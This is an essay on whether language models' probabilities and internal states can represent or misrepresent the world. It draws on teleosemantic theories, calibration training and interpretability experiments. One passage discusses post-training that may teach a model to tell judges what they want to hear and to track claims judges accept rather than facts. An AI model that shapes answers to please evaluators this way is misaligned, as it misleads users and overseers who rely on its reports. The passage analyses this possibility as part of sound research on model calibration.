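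Millikan's theory may make those contents too specific. An infected fly does not help a frog, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is waiting nearby, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that a frog's eyes could have the function of producing a state with this content only if they responded to signs of infection and crows, which they do not. Artiga thinks Millikan's theory solves the horizontal problem but not the vertical one. Being nutritious, being small and being a fly all help to explain how the prey-catching system succeeded, and none is a mere background condition.

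Paul Pietroski raises a related worry with his story of the kimu, imaginary animals that are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that there are no snorf about, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would run happily into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She replies that if only visible causes could be represented, a tortoise could not represent anything as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

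Karen Neander's theory starts instead from what the producer responds to. A sensory state R represents C, rather than some nearer cause, on two conditions:

- selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C;
- if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to something nearer, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

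The frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, so its state is about an object. But the system has never been sensitive to whether objects are nutritious, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that does not exist. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. Likewise, the kimu's state represents red. The bacterium's magnets respond to a magnetic field and not to oxygen, so if they represent anything, they represent the field.

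A frog that snaps at a pellet is then not in error, but a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, is in error when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand. The theory therefore allows for some mistakes, though it may seem to allow too few. Neander adds that the contents her theory assigns are the ones scientists need to explain how frogs see. Todd Ganson raises a more serious difficulty. He points out that vision estimates distance partly from cues that are statistically correlated with distance but not caused by it. If a state can represent only what helps to cause it, the theory cannot explain how such estimates represent distance.

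Nicholas Shea's theory begins with what a system achieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists three features of a representational system. It produces an outcome robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and conditions. Selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised that outcome. And the system's internal states are related to the environment in ways that help produce the outcome. When these relations are correlations, a state's content comes from the correlation that explains the system's success without relying on another. The frog's state correlates with small, dark, moving things, but that correlation helps explain how the frog gets fed only because such things are usually food. So the state is more plausibly about food, or flies.

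By the same reasoning, a bacterium's alignment would represent the direction of oxygen-free water. But a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet Shea's requirement of robustness, and a bacterium guided only by its magnets does not seem to meet it either. It would then represent nothing, either correctly or incorrectly. If it could also use light to find its way down, it might meet the requirement. Dretske, by contrast, thought a second detector would make no difference.

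Frances Egan objects that Shea's theory contains an unrecognised pragmatic element and that the contents it assigns do not help to explain anything, and Shea has replied to her. If Egan is right about the pragmatic element, two researchers might assign different contents to the same state without either being wrong, because one is asking how bacteria line up with a magnetic field and the other is asking how they avoid oxygen.

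### An instrument that always reads five degrees high

These theories all determine a state's content by some connection between the state and the world, so they have difficulty with a state that is connected to the world in a perfectly regular way but is always wrong. An example is a thermometer that always reads 5 °C too high. Every reading is false according to the numerals on its scale, but a user who knows about the offset can subtract five to get the correct temperature.

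Mendelovici (2012) asks in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* whether minds could be like this. Statisticians call a test reliable if it gives similar results each time, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The SAT, an American college admissions test, might be reliable without being valid if its scores tracked hours of preparation or parents' income instead of aptitude. Colour experience might also be reliable without being valid. If nothing is coloured, ripe tomatoes would regularly cause a false experience of red. The experience would still be useful, because a driver who always sees their car as red can find it in a car park.

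The original definition of this *reliable misrepresentation* required most or all of the state's attributions to be false. Artiga objected in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2014) that this definition would include predator alarms that are mostly false, which Millikan's theory already counts as errors. Mendelovici's *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016) responded by requiring all of the attributions to be false and to occur regularly with some type of condition.

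Suppose an animal's internal thermometer has a state that we take to represent 25 °C but that occurs at 20 °C. What follows depends on how the offset arose. If an injury shifted this animal's thermometer but its ancestors' thermometers were sound, Millikan, Neander and Shea can say that the state keeps the content it had in the ancestors and is therefore wrong every time. On Dretske's later theory, learning gives a state its function, so it matters whether the animal learned to use the state before the injury. Fodor considers only present dispositions. Since 20 °C now causes the state and 25 °C does not, he would have to say that the state now represents 20 °C.

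If the whole species has always had the offset and has thrived by settling wherever the state occurs, then on all five theories the state correctly represents 20 °C, and we were wrong to label it "25". The consumers succeeded at 20 °C, the producer evolved to respond to 20 °C, and the correlation with 20 °C explains the success.

Mendelovici regards this as a serious fault. On such theories, a state can be false only if something else has also gone wrong, such as an injury or a change in the environment. An error caused by a change in the environment is only temporary, because once selection begins to favour the state for its new connection, its content shifts to match. So someone who accepted such a theory and knew that colour experiences are useful could conclude, without examining any objects, that objects are coloured.

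Another consideration is psychological explanation. People can recognise a dictionary in a dark room by its weight, but they may also wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. Mendelovici suggests that we may experience heaviness as a property of the dictionary itself, although we are tracking a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. People would then recognise the book because the experience is regular, and make the wrong inference because the experience is false.

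Artiga grants that his theory rules out stable cases, but says this only restates the theory, because if a state represents whatever explains its selection, that thing must have existed. Mendelovici replies that an unacceptable consequence is no more acceptable for being obvious. A theory on which people imagine only what is true would imply that one can predict the future by imagining it, and nobody would accept that consequence just because it follows directly from the theory.

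The disagreement depends on whether anything besides a state's connections is evidence of what it represents. The numerals on the thermometer's scale are such evidence. Nothing in the animal corresponds to the number 25, which we stipulated, so there is little objection to saying that its state represents 20 °C. Colour and weight are harder cases, because introspection and mistaken inferences may provide the independent evidence that the animal lacks. An instrument without markings is more like the animal. The five theories require different facts to decide whether its readings are about a near quantity, such as the height of a float, or a far one, such as the amount of fuel.

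| Theory | What one would need to know about the device |
|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | Whether it can keep learning new ways to detect the far quantity |
| Fodor | Whether each quantity would still affect the reading if the other did not |
| Millikan | Which quantity the readings had to match for their consumers to succeed in the past |
| Neander | Which quantities it was selected or designed to respond to, and whether responding to the near one was a means of responding to the far one |
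| Shea | What task it performs, whether it does so robustly, and which correlation explains its success most directly |

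## What training gives model probabilities the function of doing

According to most theories that derive content from functions, an item gets its function from its history. A language model's history is its training, which set all of its parameters. If training gives the model's probabilities a function, then a probability of 70% can be wrong in the way a gauge's reading can, and the function determines what the probability has to match. But developers train models in stages with different objectives, so a 70% that is right by the standard of one stage might be wrong by the standard of another.

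### Whether training confers functions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein count training as a kind of selection because it retains whatever reduces the loss. On their view, the function of a setting of the weights depends on how that setting helps reduce the loss.

One difference between natural selection and training is that mutations are random, and selection then sorts the useful ones from the harmful ones. A training algorithm calculates how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that this difference is irrelevant because both processes have something that counts as a goal, and normal and abnormal ways of working toward it.

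An example supports their brief reply. Suppose two technicians are adjusting a screw on a fuel gauge. One turns it at random and keeps any turn that brings the readings closer to the fuel level. The other works out which way to turn it. Working out the direction saves time, but both technicians stop at the same setting for the same reason, which is that it makes the readings match the fuel level.

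A weight less clearly fits Neander's definition, on which an item's function depends on what earlier items of its type did. A weight is a single number that training changes repeatedly, so it has no predecessors. Dretske's account of learning fits better, and so does Garson's view that a process can confer functions by keeping some items and discarding others. On these accounts, a weight's setting has a function if it lasted because of what it contributed earlier in training.

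On a rival view, the gauge has the function of tracking the fuel because both technicians wanted it to, however they turned the screw. In a comment on a 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak compares language models to PID controllers, common industrial devices that keep a quantity such as temperature steady. Engineers tune a controller until it works well, and they tune a language model too, so in both cases people judge what counts as success. On this view, any function a model has is an assigned function.

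The output probabilities very plausibly get their function from the model's engineers, who designed the last step to give a probability for each token and chose a loss that penalises bad ones. But the engineers did not choose which internal activity would keep track of, for example, who directed a film. In Dretske's example of a rat, an experimenter decided that pressing a lever while a light was on would bring food, yet Dretske held that the state in the rat's brain got its function from the rat's learning. If he was right, a function can belong to the learner even though somebody else set the reward.

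One might object that food matters to the rat regardless of who runs the experiment, whereas a low loss matters only to a model's developers. Cojocariu (2026) makes a related claim in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, which argues that only organisms achieve the basic connection with the world on which language depends, through encounters in which things matter to them. Selected-effect theories impose no such condition, since they base an item's function only on why the item persists. This disagreement affects whether a model represents anything for itself, but not whether its probabilities can be wrong, since an assigned function is enough for that.

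If functions depend on history, nobody can identify them from the weights alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. It would produce the same text, but they hold that its internal states would have no functions, just as the parts of Davidson's replica have none. They also imagine a model that has had only pretraining but happens to reach the same weights as a model that has also had post-training. It would have whatever functions pretraining can give, but would lack those the other model got from post-training.

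Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, takes from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever the related point that if meaning depends partly on things outside a system, examining the system's inner workings may not be enough to tell whether it produces anything meaningful. Judging whether a model's probability of 70% is an error may therefore require knowing how its developers trained it.

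### One coin and three objectives

A variant of Wagner and Abend's biased coin shows how much the objective matters. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but 70% of the written reports of its tosses say "heads" because people find heads more worth mentioning. A model must assign heads a probability q.

In pretraining, the model predicts the reports. If q is 0.7, its average loss in bits (using log₂ instead of ln) is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74, or about 0.88. If q is 0.6, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.32, or about 0.91. Pretraining therefore favours 0.7, even though the true figure for the coin is 0.6.

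Next, suppose developers reward the model each time it calls a toss correctly. If it says "heads" with probability q, the share of correct calls is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This rises with q, so the model does best by always saying "heads".

Finally, suppose the model has to state a probability that the coin lands heads, and its reward depends on that probability and on how the coin lands. A *proper scoring rule* sets such rewards so that stating the true probability gives the best average result. One example is the Brier score, a penalty of (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which is smallest when q is 0.6.

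| Objective | q = 60% | q = 70% | q = 100% | Best q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss on written reports | 0.91 bits | 0.88 bits | Unlimited | 70% |
| Correct calls of the toss | 52% | 54% | 60% | 100% |
| Low Brier penalty on actual tosses | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 60% |

A 70% probability of heads matches the reports but is 10 points higher than the coin's actual rate of 60%. It is too low for calling the toss, because a model that answers "tails" 30% of the time will be right less often than one that always answers "heads". On theories that base functions on selection, what the probability is supposed to match depends on which of these objectives shaped the model. If a badly trained model gave 62% after pretraining, its probability would be too low for the reports but nearly right for the coin, and further pretraining would make it less accurate about the coin.

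The first and third objectives favor different figures because developers score the model against different outcomes, not because the formulas differ. The pretraining loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so the best figure under either is the frequency of the outcomes being scored. If developers applied the pretraining loss to actual tosses, the best figure would be 60%, and if they applied the Brier score to the written reports, it would be 70%.

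### Estimating text, giving answers and estimating events

Wagner and Abend distinguish three tasks: estimating how text continues, predicting the best answer, and estimating the probability of an event. The prompt also helps determine which task a probability serves. Suppose a model has had only pretraining and the text so far is "I didn't see the toss, but my guess is". People who know the coin favours heads and want to be right will always write "heads" here. The correct probability that the next word is "heads" is then close to 100%, although the model's training has not changed. Writers say "heads" as often as the coin lands heads only where they have seen the result and report it faithfully, whichever way it falls.

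For evidence, Wagner and Abend mainly reinterpret other researchers' results. In one study, Hu and Levy compared a model's probabilities for the next word when it continued the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" and when it was asked which word was most likely to come next. The probabilities differed, and Hu and Levy treated the gap as a shortcoming of the model. Wagner and Abend argue that the probabilities should differ. When the model continues the phrase, it should give "are" a probability equal to the word's frequency after such phrases. But if "are" is the most frequent continuation, it is the best answer to the question, and the model should give it a probability close to 100% there.

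They make a similar reply to Yona and colleagues, who compared how decisively a model words its answers with its probability of generating them. When asked when Mark Bils was born, a model might give a date alone or add that it is not sure. To be right as often as possible, the model should always give the date most likely to be correct, even if that likelihood is low. The model can therefore have a 95% probability of giving a date that has only a 30% chance of being right, and its wording can convey the uncertainty.

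On this reading, much of the overconfidence that researchers find in post-trained models is not a malfunction. A fuel warning light is not overconfident just because it is either on or off, since it isn't meant to show degrees of probability. Wagner and Abend count the common finding of overconfidence as evidence for their account, but it is weak evidence, because anything that raises probabilities would produce it. The three Mistral models are more informative. Both post-trained versions were answering questions, but the one trained on preferences was worse calibrated, so the difference more likely came from the training objective than from the question format.

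The choice of standard matters more when people disagree about facts. Wagner and Abend describe a model that answers a question about the shape of the Earth in proportion to the opinions in a 2022 survey of American adults. It answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time, and "not sure" 10% of the time. These frequencies may accurately estimate public opinion, but the model confidently tells one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Some researchers nevertheless define a calibrated model as one whose probabilities match the proportions of people who choose each label. By that definition, a model that gave a flat Earth a probability of 10% would be calibrated, although the evidence supports a far lower probability.

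Wagner and Abend accept that the stated probabilities they recommend are currently often badly calibrated. They attribute this to the models rather than the method, because a model with better knowledge and reasoning would state better probabilities, whereas a model that predicted text better would only reproduce the text's biases more exactly.

### Tracking the world in order to predict text

On the narrowest view, pretraining gives a model functions that concern only text. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021, though he has since modified his position, that predicting words is a task within language. Grindrod agrees and supports the point with a thought experiment. If developers trained a model on text in a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing, the model would presumably learn to predict the text just as well. So success at prediction does not require any function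 that involves the world.

The thought experiment establishes less than it seems to. An engineer could connect a fuel gauge to a signal generator that imitates a tank, and the needle would move just as well as it does in a car. A gauge in a car would still have the function of tracking fuel. How a system would behave in other surroundings does not determine what explains its success in its own. Actual models learn from text full of words that refer to things.

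Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model may have to represent the world to predict text. Internal states that track the physics, for example, would help it predict the words of a physics textbook. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this more precise by distinguishing a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from *ultimate* functions that it serves by doing so, just as a heart keeps an animal alive by pumping blood.

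They also argue that training pushes models to develop such functions. There are far more possible descriptions than situations to describe. For example, people can mention who directed *Fight Club* in thousands of wordings, across reviews, quizzes, obituaries and lists. A model could memorise each wording separately, but it would need far fewer parameters to record the fact once and use it for all of them. Training should therefore favour internal states that track the situations that texts describe.

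Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello and seems to keep track of the board. Othello has fixed rules, so the state of the board determines exactly which moves are legal, but ordinary text is rarely so constrained. In their 2026 post, they make the argument from pretraining only tentatively and consider it most plausible for formal domains like Othello.

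Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to states inside the model, and the output probability may have a different function. Suppose a coin lands heads 120 times and tails 80 times in 200 tosses, and people report 70 of the heads and 30 of the tails. A model might have one internal state that tracks the coin, at 60%, and another that tracks how much more readily people report heads than tails, and combine them to predict that 70% of the reports will be heads. The first state would have the function of matching the coin, because matching it helps the model predict the reports. But the output would have the function of matching the reports, because moving it to 60% would raise the loss, and further training would move it back.

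A frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, which is one reason to say that it represents objects. In pretraining, by contrast, any tracking of the world is a means of matching text. A 70% probability for "True" after the statement about Fincher is therefore right by the standard of pretraining if "True" follows 70% of such statements in text of that kind.

### What post-training adds

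After pretraining, developers usually reward a model for meeting standards other than resemblance to existing text, such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on this stage. The version of their paper published in 2026 sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information.

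They think the first condition is easy to meet. Language models have no direct contact with the world, but the people who wrote their training text do. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

They describe a simplified case to show how a model could meet the second condition. Judges compare pairs of answers and pick the one in each pair that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation, a training algorithm, then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Training keeps internal states that carry information about the facts because they help the model produce the preferred answers, and so these states acquire the function of tracking the facts. A model that often gets things wrong could still have such states, since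 a state can perform its function badly.

Training responds to judges' verdicts, however, so if judges share a misconception, training will favour states that lead the model to repeat it. When setting out the sceptical case, Goldstein and Levinstein describe post-training as teaching models to tell people what they want to hear. One could therefore say that the states have the function of tracking what judges accept. The case for content about the facts is stronger if judges check answers against good sources, since the facts then help to explain their verdicts, and weaker if they go by how convincing an answer sounds. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow in their post that the content of a model's states may not match human concepts, since a model may track whatever matters for its reward. One example might be a category such as "claims that judges tend to accept".

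Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a comparatively minor procedure like fine-tuning determined whether a model represents anything, since models such as GPT-3 produced impressive text without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive output and meaning are separate matters. Simple organisms can have states that represent something, and a complex system could produce fluent text without having any. This seems right, because the question is why a state is there, and a short process can explain that. The objection also has less factual support now, because fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, as their 2026 post notes.

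None of this gives the output probabilities the function of matching how often answers are true. If judges prefer the answer that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* to the answer that Martin Scorsese did, training makes the first answer more probable relative to the second, but the judges' choice doesn't determine whether its probability should be 70% or 95%. The main limit on the increase is the usual penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. This stage therefore weakens the pressure on output probabilities to match frequencies, even though it also gives the best reason to think that some internal states track facts. Afterwards, a probability of 70% mainly measures how readily the model gives an answer. If the answer is true, the training objective penalizes the remaining 30%, however uncertain the evidence was.

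### Meaning that comes from the language

Grindrod proposes to leave the model's internal states aside. A model writes with words that already have meanings, and he draws on two theories of language to argue that it can use them meaningfully whether or not it has mental states.

The first comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a community associates a body of information with each name. People who deal directly with the named thing are *producers*, who can add to this information. Everyone else is a *consumer*, who relies on the information from producers when using the name. (Millikan uses "consumer" differently.) Everybody alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and can still use it to refer to Aristotle. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. As evidence that they have absorbed the relevant information, he cites studies in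 which models with only pretraining often correctly classified names as those of people, places or organisations.

The second is Millikan's account of language, which applies her theory of functions to words. A word or grammatical form survives because speakers and hearers both benefit from its usual effect. Declarative sentences, for example, survive because they produce true beliefs in hearers. A particular sentence inherits this function from earlier ones, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. An ant's track in the sand that happens to spell a sentence has no such ancestry. A language model produces a word because of how people have used it before, so Grindrod concludes that the model's words have this ancestry.

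He says this isn't true of a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous word, because its statistics are too shallow to capture why people use the word. It isn't obvious where to draw the line between that program and a large model.

Applied to probabilities, Grindrod's account distinguishes the figures a model writes from the ones it computes for its next token. If a model writes that a claim is "70% likely", the phrase has its ordinary English meaning and is about the claim, not about text. It can therefore be wrong about the facts even if training never rewarded the model for getting it right. Next-token probabilities are not phrases in any language, and nobody has used and copied them to tell people things, so they inherit no meaning from earlier uses. They acquire a meaning only if somebody displays them with a label such as "chance that this is true".

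This does not show that the model itself represents the probability. The figures in a printed rainfall table also have an ordinary meaning and can be wrong about the rain. Grindrod accepts this limit because his claim is about what the words mean, not what the model thinks.

### Training that scores stated confidence

The coin's third objective, a proper scoring rule applied to actual results, also has a counterpart in the training of language models. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason about a question, give an answer, and then write down how confident it was. The reward for each attempt was

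reward = c − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A correct answer with a confidence of 70% earns 1 − 0.09, or 0.91. An incorrect answer with the same confidence earns −0.49.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model earns the most reward on average by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². A model could avoid any penalty for bad calibration by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%, but it would earn 0, which is less than p² for any answer with some chance of being right. For the coin, "heads" with a confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average, "tails" with 40% earns 0.16, and "heads" with 100% earns 0.20.

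Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the reward used the logarithmic score from pretraining, answering "heads" with 60% confidence would give an average reward of 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07. The model would do better to answer "banana" with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had only been pretrained. In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining information from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question, including both, one or neither of the relevant ones, so that it would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. They compared the combined reward with the usual reward for correct answers alone. They also tested two other sources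 of confidence for the model trained on correctness alone: its token probabilities for the answer, and a separate classifier trained to predict whether the answer was right. Finally, they tested the models on six other collections of questions.

| Source of the confidence figure | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score | Calibration error on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after pretraining only | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 40 points |
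| Stated, after reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points |
| Token probabilities, same model | 63.0% | 36 points | 0.72 | 42 points |
| Separate classifier, same model | 63.0% | 7 points | 0.66 | 24 points |
| Stated, after the combined reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 21 points |

The ranking score is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The combined reward reduced the calibration error from 37 points to 3 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On mathematics, with 15,000 training problems, it reduced the error from 26 points to 10.

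The model rewarded only for correctness scored as it would have if it had always stated 100% confidence. It was right 63% of the time, so that confidence would be 37 points too high, and a constant figure cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Its reward never depended on a stated confidence, so training gave that figure no function. The same model's token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any other source, but they were almost as badly calibrated. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while it is reasoning, so the probability of that answer is already high when the model writes it down. These probabilities are informative but badly labelled, like the dial with "99% empty" painted over the E.

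The combined reward gives stated confidence a clearer function of matching facts than pretraining or preference training gives token probabilities. Training changed the weights whenever the stated confidence failed to match how often the model's answers were correct. On any theory that derives functions from learning, a stated 70% is therefore an error if only half of the answers given with that confidence are right. The researchers also intended this function, so those who think that engineers assign all of a model's functions should agree.

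Training still links confidence to the facts only indirectly. For HotpotQA, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched a stored reference answer. If the reference was wrong, or gave a name in another form, training penalised confidence in a true answer. As with judges, one can say that the model's probability has the function of predicting a match with the reference, or of predicting truth by means of the reference. The second description is more natural where the references are nearly always right, but the training data alone do not rule out the first. Scoring against the results of events such as coin tosses or elections would make the link more direct, although somebody would still have to record those results.

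The frequency that the figure has to match depends on the model. Damani and colleagues point out that a model's answer, once given, is either right or wrong. A probability between 0 and 1 makes sense only relative to limited information or computing power. The best figure for a given model is the share of correct answers among the questions that it cannot tell apart. A better-informed model could get more reward by stating 95% for some of those questions and 20% for others.

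The function belongs to the written figure, not to the next-token probabilities. If 60% is the best confidence to state, the model gets the highest reward by always writing "60%", so those tokens should have a probability close to 100%. Someone who looked only at the token probabilities would see near certainty, even though the model wrote that it was only 60% confident.

The stated figure still had an error of 21 points on other collections of questions. On a historical theory, the figure keeps its function there but performs it less well, as a gauge does on a slope. On HotpotQA, the separate classifier, a second model that only reads the first one's answers, did almost as well as the model trained on the combined reward. The classifier has the same function, but it is an instrument attached to the model that answers the questions. Even the model trained on the combined reward writes its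 confidence after its answer, so the written figure cannot have influenced that answer.

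## Checking that the system itself uses the state

When a model writes its confidence after its answer, the written figure comes too late to influence the answer. Similarly, a fuel gauge's needle affects the driver but not the car. If engineers also wire the gauge's float to a device that switches off the air conditioning when fuel is low, the car itself responds to the float's signal, though still not to the needle. If the float sticks, the device will act at the wrong time.

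Showing that a state represents something for the system that contains it, and not only for the system's users, requires showing that the system depends on that state. On Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends partly on its consumer, so a state that nothing responds to has no content. A language model has outputs that people read and internal states that its later layers respond to. Researchers can alter the internal states to see what changes.

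### Representations and relays

A state can have effects that don't depend on what it means. An opera singer's high note may break a glass, but the meaning of her words has nothing to do with it. The philosopher William Ramsey therefore argued in 2007 that we should call something a representation only if it functions as one.

Rupert's *Representation and Mental Representation* sets out Ramsey's argument that theories basing content on information or causation rely on relations that exist throughout nature. Parts of the immune system and of a thermostat, for example, respond reliably to one thing and set off another. Ramsey calls a brain state that does only this a mere relay. We can explain what it does by saying what triggers it and what it triggers, without mentioning content. Ramsey thinks this remains true even if the state has acquired a function or belongs to a complex system.

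Rupert replies that this argument would rule out too much. Electrostatic forces act everywhere, and they also help to explain how cells copy DNA into RNA, but nobody concludes that "nucleic acid" is an empty concept. What matters is what a common ingredient does as part of a particular kind of system. Rupert counts a state that carries information as a mental representation if

- it helps to explain intelligent behaviour as part of a larger system of interacting components;
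- it does so partly by making a difference to behaviour towards the thing it is about;
- its role depends on distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning by correcting errors.

For example, a state that tracks John may lead someone to greet him and return a book he lent. If the same state leads the person to say "Hi, John" to a stranger, we can explain the mistake by saying that the state misrepresented the stranger as John.

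The comparison with DNA shows that a common relation can still have a special role, but Ramsey could answer that a long chain of relays still consists only of relays. Rupert's better point is that some states have no fixed effect. For example, cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges help a person see a table, and the person may then put a cup on it or push it against a door to keep out intruders. A language model easily meets the third condition, because Rupert's examples of cognitive processes include backpropagation, the method used in training to calculate how each weight contributed to an error. The second condition is harder to establish, but experiments can test it.

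### Three criteria for language models

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for when a pattern of internal activity represents a property of a model's input, and gives a test for each.

| Criterion | What must be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activity carries information about the property | A probe can predict the property from the activity |
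| Use | The model uses this information in its task | Removing the information makes the output worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | The activity can be wrong about the property | Where the model has made a mistake, correcting the information improves the output in the expected way |

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal activity. Its success on new examples sets a lower limit on the mutual information between the activity and the property. If half of all grammatical subjects are singular, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a subject is singular or plural. If a probe predicts this with an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activity carries at least 0.8 bits about it.

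The second test requires the output to change in the way we would expect from losing the removed information. Suppose a model gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1% after "The man with the children". If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model instead gives "was" a 99% probability, it is still choosing a singular verb, so the edit must have disturbed something else.

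Harding illustrates the third test with a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may have processed "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could edit the model's activity so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activity misrepresented the word.

Both edits are hard to make without also changing information about other properties, because the same activity carries information about many of them. Harding requires probes for the other properties to give nearly the same results before and after an edit. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the activity, so Harding uses probes in their place and requires an edit to work on every plausible probe. No experiment can check every property and every probe, and Harding offers the tests as an ideal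 that experiments can approach.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a particular task, which makes their results less general. The third criterion does add little evidence about whether a model uses a state. But it is the only one of the three that traces a mistake to a state that was wrong, and the possibility of such mistakes separated representation from indication.

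### Why a successful probe shows only indication

A model computes its internal activity from the text, so the activity cannot contain more information about the text's grammar than the text does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that it also contains no less, under the mild assumption that, roughly, different sentences always produce different activity. On that assumption, even a model with random weights would carry all the information about grammar that its input contains, and a sufficiently powerful probe could find it even though the model had learned nothing.

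Researchers often allow only linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activity, because later layers could easily read information in that form. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes having information in a usable form from using it. While a rat looks for food in a maze, its brain might carry easily readable information about the texture of the walls that doesn't affect where the rat goes.

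Information also does not distinguish accurate states from inaccurate ones, as with the gauge whose labels a mechanic swapped. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and at first reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual states carry as much information as anyone else's, but we call them wrong because of how the person acts on them.

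### Editing the board in Othello

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the small model that predicts Othello moves for a 2022 experiment that combined probes with edits. They trained it only on lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules, but it learned to give high probabilities to legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to tell from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the probes had an error rate of only 1.7%.

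A probe's success at reading the board from the model's activity does not show that the model keeps track of the board. The activity might record only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules during its own training could compute the board from that list. Or the model might track the board in one part of its activity while the probe reads another part that the model does not use.

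Editing the activity can rule out these explanations. A legal move in Othello must trap at least one of the opponent's pieces, so changing the colour of one piece can change which moves are legal elsewhere. The researchers altered the activity so that a probe would read one square differently, and left the list of moves as it was. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the model uses its internal board, and it shows that the board can guide predictions even when it is false of the actual game. To meet Harding's third test as well, researchers would have to find an illegal move that the model made without any editing and show that correcting its internal board prevents it.

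This was an early result from a small model, and later work revised the account of what the model tracks. The original probes were small neural networks, because linear probes for black and white did much worse. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well for detecting whether a square holds a piece belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. That distinction suits a model that has to predict moves for both sides in turn. So the first experiment described the squares differently from how the model represents them, even though its probes were accurate and its edits worked.

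### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Experiments on confidence also need to check whether the model uses what a probe finds. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to whether a model knows about a person or thing. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features were active almost only for names the model knew, and others almost only for names it didn't know. When the researchers increased the activity of a known-name feature in a question about a made-up athlete, the model was more likely to invent an answer.

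In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, uses these features to decide when to answer. They first repeated the usual experiment, *steering*, which adds a feature to the model's activity. With the unknown-name feature added, the model declined to answer 79% of 400 questions, up from 33%. But steering added about twice as much activity as the model normally has at that point, and pushed the feature beyond any value it took on ordinary questions.

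On 400 other questions, Che and Li set the feature to a chosen value only at the name. A high but natural value raised the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. An extreme value raised it by 12 points, but this does not show that the model normally uses the feature to decide whether to decline, because an extreme value can disrupt processes that do not normally depend on the feature.

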